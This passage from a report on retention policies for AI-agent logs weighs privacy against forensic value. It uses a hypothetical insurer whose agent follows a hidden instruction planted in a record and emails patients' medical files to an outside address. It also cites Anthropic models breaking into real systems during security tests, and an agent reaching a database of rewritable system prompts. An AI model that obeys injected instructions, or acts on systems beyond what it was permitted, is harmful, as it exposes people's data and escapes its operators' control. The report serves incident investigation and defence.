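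An incident involving an AI agent can go undiscovered for half a year. In late July 2026, Anthropic found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests, the earliest in April. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

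Anthropic could find these incidents only because it had kept the transcripts. But most companies' logs contain more of other people's correspondence than a lab's test transcripts do, so the case supports keeping test logs for a long time more than it supports doing the same with customers' mail.

Under the matrix, the insurer could answer these questions:

| Question | Day 2 | Day 45 | Day 200 |
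|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent read? | The email and three medical files | The email; the files through references | In part: the files through references, but not the email's text |
| Which instruction did it follow? | The hidden text in record 3 | The hidden text in record 3 | In part: the outside address came from record 3, but the wording is gone |
| What left, and where did it go? | The message, the files and the address | The message and the address; the files through references | In part: the files through references, but only a code for the address |
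| Whose data was it? | Three patients | The same, through references | The same, through references |

The references work on day 200 only if the key service still has the key it used on the day of the theft. With a new 32-byte key every day, 406 days of keys take up about 13 kilobytes, so there is no reason to delete them sooner. The medical database must also keep old versions of its files.

Investigators often can't answer the third question even with plentiful logs. IBM reports that its incident responders often see everything an intruder did but can't determine which files were in a large upload. The insurer's log would have the same gap if it didn't compare the attachment with the retrieved files, because Record 6 shows that the agent read three files but doesn't prove that it sent all three.

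The second question matters most to the handler, who would still be the obvious suspect on day 200 if investigators had only the other metadata. The note about the source of the address points to the email instead. The claims mailbox may also still hold the original email, and the coded reference would help an investigator find it. If the attacker had planted the instruction on a web page, the page would probably have changed by then.

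The note has limits. An attacker could spell out the address in words, and a literal search would then find no match anywhere. That result would still show the handler that the address was not in the handler's request. The log also can't show what caused the model's choice, only that the email contained an instruction to do what the agent then did.

An ordinary program should make these comparisons, because language models tend to fill gaps in a reduced log. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on records of 64 actions by agents in a simulated bank. The models had to identify where a value, such as an account number, had appeared earlier and which record the agent had cited for it. Agents cited records by short labels, and some versions of the log lacked the table that linked labels to records.

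Without the table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found every earlier appearance of the values. But in 26 of the 28 cases that required the table to identify the cited record, it made a claim the evidence could not support. Because 22 of these claims happened to be right, spot checks against the full log would have made the model look reliable. With the table, it gave supported answers in 24 of the 28 cases. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels handled every case correctly, including those where the right answer was "insufficient evidence".

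The insurer should therefore keep any such table with the class 2 metadata. The table contains only labels and record numbers, so it reveals very little.

### Three policies compared

The *record-day*, one record kept for one day, is a useful measure of exposure. To compare policies by class, the calculation below counts all the fields of one class in a record as one part. When first written, the insurer's ten records have one part in class 1, nine in class 2, three in class 3, three in class 4 and five in class 5.

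Under the matrix, the logger removes the token from record 5, whose remaining text moves to class 4. It also stores each message once. Class 5 then holds one set of medical files and two texts that the agent wrote after reading them.

| Measure | Keep everything for a year | Keep nothing | Follow the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 record-days | 1 × 365 = 365 | 0 | 1 × 1,095 = 1,095 |
| Class 2 record-days | 9 × 365 = 3,285 | 0 | 9 × 406 = 3,654 |
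| Class 3 record-days | 3 × 365 = 1,095 | 0 | 3 × 154 = 462 |
| Class 4 record-days | 3 × 365 = 1,095 | 0 | 4 × 154 = 616 |
| Class 5 record-days | 5 × 365 = 1,825 | 0 | 1 × 30 + 2 × 154 = 338 |
| Questions answered in full, of 12 | 12 | 0 | 9 |
| Questions answered in part | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The 12 questions are the four above, each asked on the three dates. Compared with keeping everything, the matrix cuts the record-days in classes 4 and 5 by 67%, from 2,920 to 954, but it leaves three answers on day 200 incomplete.

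The reduction is larger for the medical files. If the insurer keeps everything, it stores four copies for 365 days each, or 1,460 copy-days. Under the matrix, it stores one copy for 30 days. Storing each message once would save 1,095 copy-days, about three quarters of the total reduction, even if the insurer kept the remaining copy for a year. An insurer that can't agree on shorter retention periods could start by removing duplicates.

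Keeping everything allows the most questions to be answered, but only if someone asks them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler writes, "Logs no one queries are archaeology." A full record may also lack the fact in dispute. *When Agents Act Unwatched (2026)* notes that a tool history may show that a message was sent but not which request authorised its recipient. The insurer would have this problem under either policy if it did not log the permission rule.

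If the insurer kept no log, nobody could steal customers' letters from it, but the files in the medical database would still be at risk. After this incident, the insurer would not know which patients to warn unless the database or the mail service had kept its own records.

### A stolen log store

If a thief copies the store and also obtains the keys, the matrix reduces the loss but does not prevent it. At the volumes and $20 of harm per record given in the section on retention, the thief gets content from about 422,000 tasks instead of a million, and does $8.4 million of harm instead of $20 million. If one task in ten involves medical files, the thief gets about 8,200 sets of them, compared with 400,000, counting duplicates, under the policy of keeping everything. Without the keys, the thief can read only the metadata that the insurer leaves unencrypted.

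The matrix fails if an intruder can write to the database as well as read it. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes how an AI agent from the company CodeWall reached a database behind Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI assistant, exposing tens of millions of chat messages. The database reportedly also held 95 system prompts that an intruder could have rewritten, and staff would have kept trusting the altered assistant.

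The insurer's matrix has no row for its agent's standing instructions. The insurer should store them outside the log's database, record a hash of each version, and keep old versions for the life of the agent plus three years, the period that Microsoft's template gives for policy versions. This adds only a few text files a year, so storage costs almost nothing.

### A curious insider

An analyst who wants to read a neighbour's claim can't open the email without a case and a second person's approval. This follows the ICO's advice that only selected people should be able to view full logs.

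Class 2 is easier to exploit. Suppose the analyst knows that the neighbour reported an accident at 11:20 on a Monday. About seven tasks start in a typical minute. If one that started at 11:20 shows a medical lookup, the analyst may guess that the neighbour was hurt. The analyst could then use the code for the policy number to find the rest of that day's tasks on the same claim.

The insurer could use a new code for each task, but this may not prevent traces from being linked to the same customer. Xu and colleagues tested whether a program could tell that two traces concerned the same customer and data. In one workflow, it ranked a matching pair above a non-matching pair 96% of the time when the traces contained a new set of pseudonyms for each run, and 66% of the time when they contained comparison facts. In the other two workflows, it did equally well with both versions. Matching traces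 also shared the same input data, so the figures probably overstate how easily the program could match traces by customer alone.

Comparison facts therefore seem safer to give developers, but they can make repairs harder. In a separate test with another diagnostic program, facts led to a correct output in 39 of 42 faulty cases, and pseudonyms did in all 42. The insurer could give developers the facts by default and let them request pseudonyms for a fault they can't repair. Security analysts still need codes that last longer than one task, so the risk remains in their case.

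### A patient's request for their data

On day 100, one of the three patients asks what the insurer's log contains about them. The policy number is still readable, so the insurer can find record 6 directly. After day 154, the key service would have to compute the patient's code under each day's key and search for up to 406 codes, which a computer can do in moments.

The raw entries would mean little to the patient. *When Agents Act Unwatched* found that several systems produced detailed technical histories but no equivalent record for the person affected. The insurer should explain in plain words that an agent read the patient's file and sent it to an unknown address.

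The matrix fails if the patient also appears in someone else's email, for example as a passenger in another customer's car. The insurer can't search sealed emails for a name without opening content from hundreds of thousands of tasks. Software could list the names in each email before sealing it, but it would miss some, and the list would reveal who appears in whose emails. Asking the patient which accidents or claims they were involved in, and searching only those, would be better. The GDPR's Recital 63 allows a controller with a large amount of data to ask for these details. The answer may still be incomplete, and the insurer should tell the patient so.

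### A legal hold

Suppose the insurer discovers the theft on day 45 and expects the patients to sue. It places a hold on the task's logs, which preserves the email, the outgoing message and the metadata. The logged copies of the medical files expired on day 30, so the hold must also cover the original versions in the medical database. If an administrator has already overwritten one, the insurer can no longer use the references to establish what the thief received. Keeping old versions for 406 days would prevent this, but the database would hold more medical data.

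A lawsuit may also require evidence that has no row in the matrix. EDRM's *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence* (2026) describes an incident in which the evidence included the agents' messages, access records, alerts, code and a trail of human decisions. The insurer needs additional rows for approvals, incident reports and deletion entries. Microsoft's template suggests keeping approvals for three years, incident reports for five years and deletion entries for one year. One year is enough here because a deletion entry made on day 154 lasts until day 519, after the remaining metadata have expired.

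The template's legal references need checking before anyone relies on them. For example, the bill number it gives for Colorado's AI Act belongs to an earlier insurance law.

If the insurer discovers the theft only on day 200, a hold comes too late to save the email. The written schedule and the deletion entry would help the insurer show that it deleted the email routinely, before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit.

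### A field in the wrong class

The matrix wrongly puts the exact size of every message and file in class 2, on the assumption that a number identifies nobody. An administrator of the medical database can often list file sizes without opening the files, and could compare those sizes with the log to work out whose files the agent read.

Xu and colleagues found this kind of leak in all 15 versions of their traces. An attacker who already knew how many rows each customer had could identify the right customer from the row count alone in 97 of 240 runs. Only three of the 32 possible customers had any rows, which made the task easier than it would be with thousands of policies. But a file's exact size in bytes is usually more distinctive than a row count.

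Removing seven counters from the version with comparison facts stopped the attack, and the original diagnostic program still made every repair. The insurer could likewise round sizes for new records, because it already records which files match each attachment.

Old records are harder to correct because the exact sizes are part of the hash chain. Rounding them would make a lawful correction look like tampering, unless each field has its own salt and commitment. At 64 bytes per field, with six fields per record, nine event records per task and a million tasks a year, these would take up about 3.5 gigabytes a year. That is little storage, but the insurer has to include them from the start. Otherwise, it must either leave the sizes exposed for up to 406 days or end the old chain and start a new one with an outside witness.

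### A version for small organisations

The strongest practical objection to the matrix is that few companies could run it. It needs a key service, a second approver who is available at night, someone to check the access records, and software that stores each message once. A broker with six employees has none of these, and a badly run key service could lose the evidence altogether. A second approval is also a weaker safeguard in a firm where the two approvers work closely together.

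The objection is right about the full matrix, but much of its benefit comes from settings that one person can manage. The smallest useful version has four rules:

1. Keep metadata for every task for a year, including addresses, permission rules and references to each file the agent read or sent.
2. Remove credentials before storage, and cancel any that get through.
3. Keep content in a separate store that deletes it after 30 days. One person who does not build the agent holds the login, and the owner receives an email whenever someone uses it.
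4. When something looks wrong, copy the whole task to a case folder with its own deletion date.

For the insurer's theft, this version holds 240 record-days of content (eight parts for 30 days), including health data, compared with 954 under the matrix. Its records are enough to answer eight of the 12 questions in full and two in part. One advantage over the matrix is that the thief's address is still readable on day 200. But names and policy numbers also stay readable for a year, which raises the class 3 total from 462 record-days to 1,095.

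The main loss is the planted instruction, which disappears after day 30 along with the handler's best defence. If the firm kept content for 90 days, it could answer ten questions in full, and the content would come to 720 record-days. The longer period seems worthwhile for a firm whose agent mostly reads routine mail, but a medical practice has more reason to keep the 30-day limit.

Some commercial tools already fit these rules. According to Grafana's *Data handling and privacy*, its service for monitoring agents deletes conversations after 30 days by default, while metrics and traces have separate retention periods. Its integrations for coding agents send only metadata unless the user chooses otherwise. An organisation can base its written policy on ISED's *Log Management Policy*, a Canadian government template with blanks for the organisation and the person responsible.

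Defaults can also leave a firm without evidence. GitLab, for example, does not store agents' audit events until someone turns storage on. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man warns that a firm may be unable to prove what data an attacker accessed unless it has collected prompts, tool calls, retrieved sources and changes to plugins. A small firm should run a test task with an invented customer, check the next day that both stores contain records of the task, and check on day 31 that the content is gone and the metadata remain.
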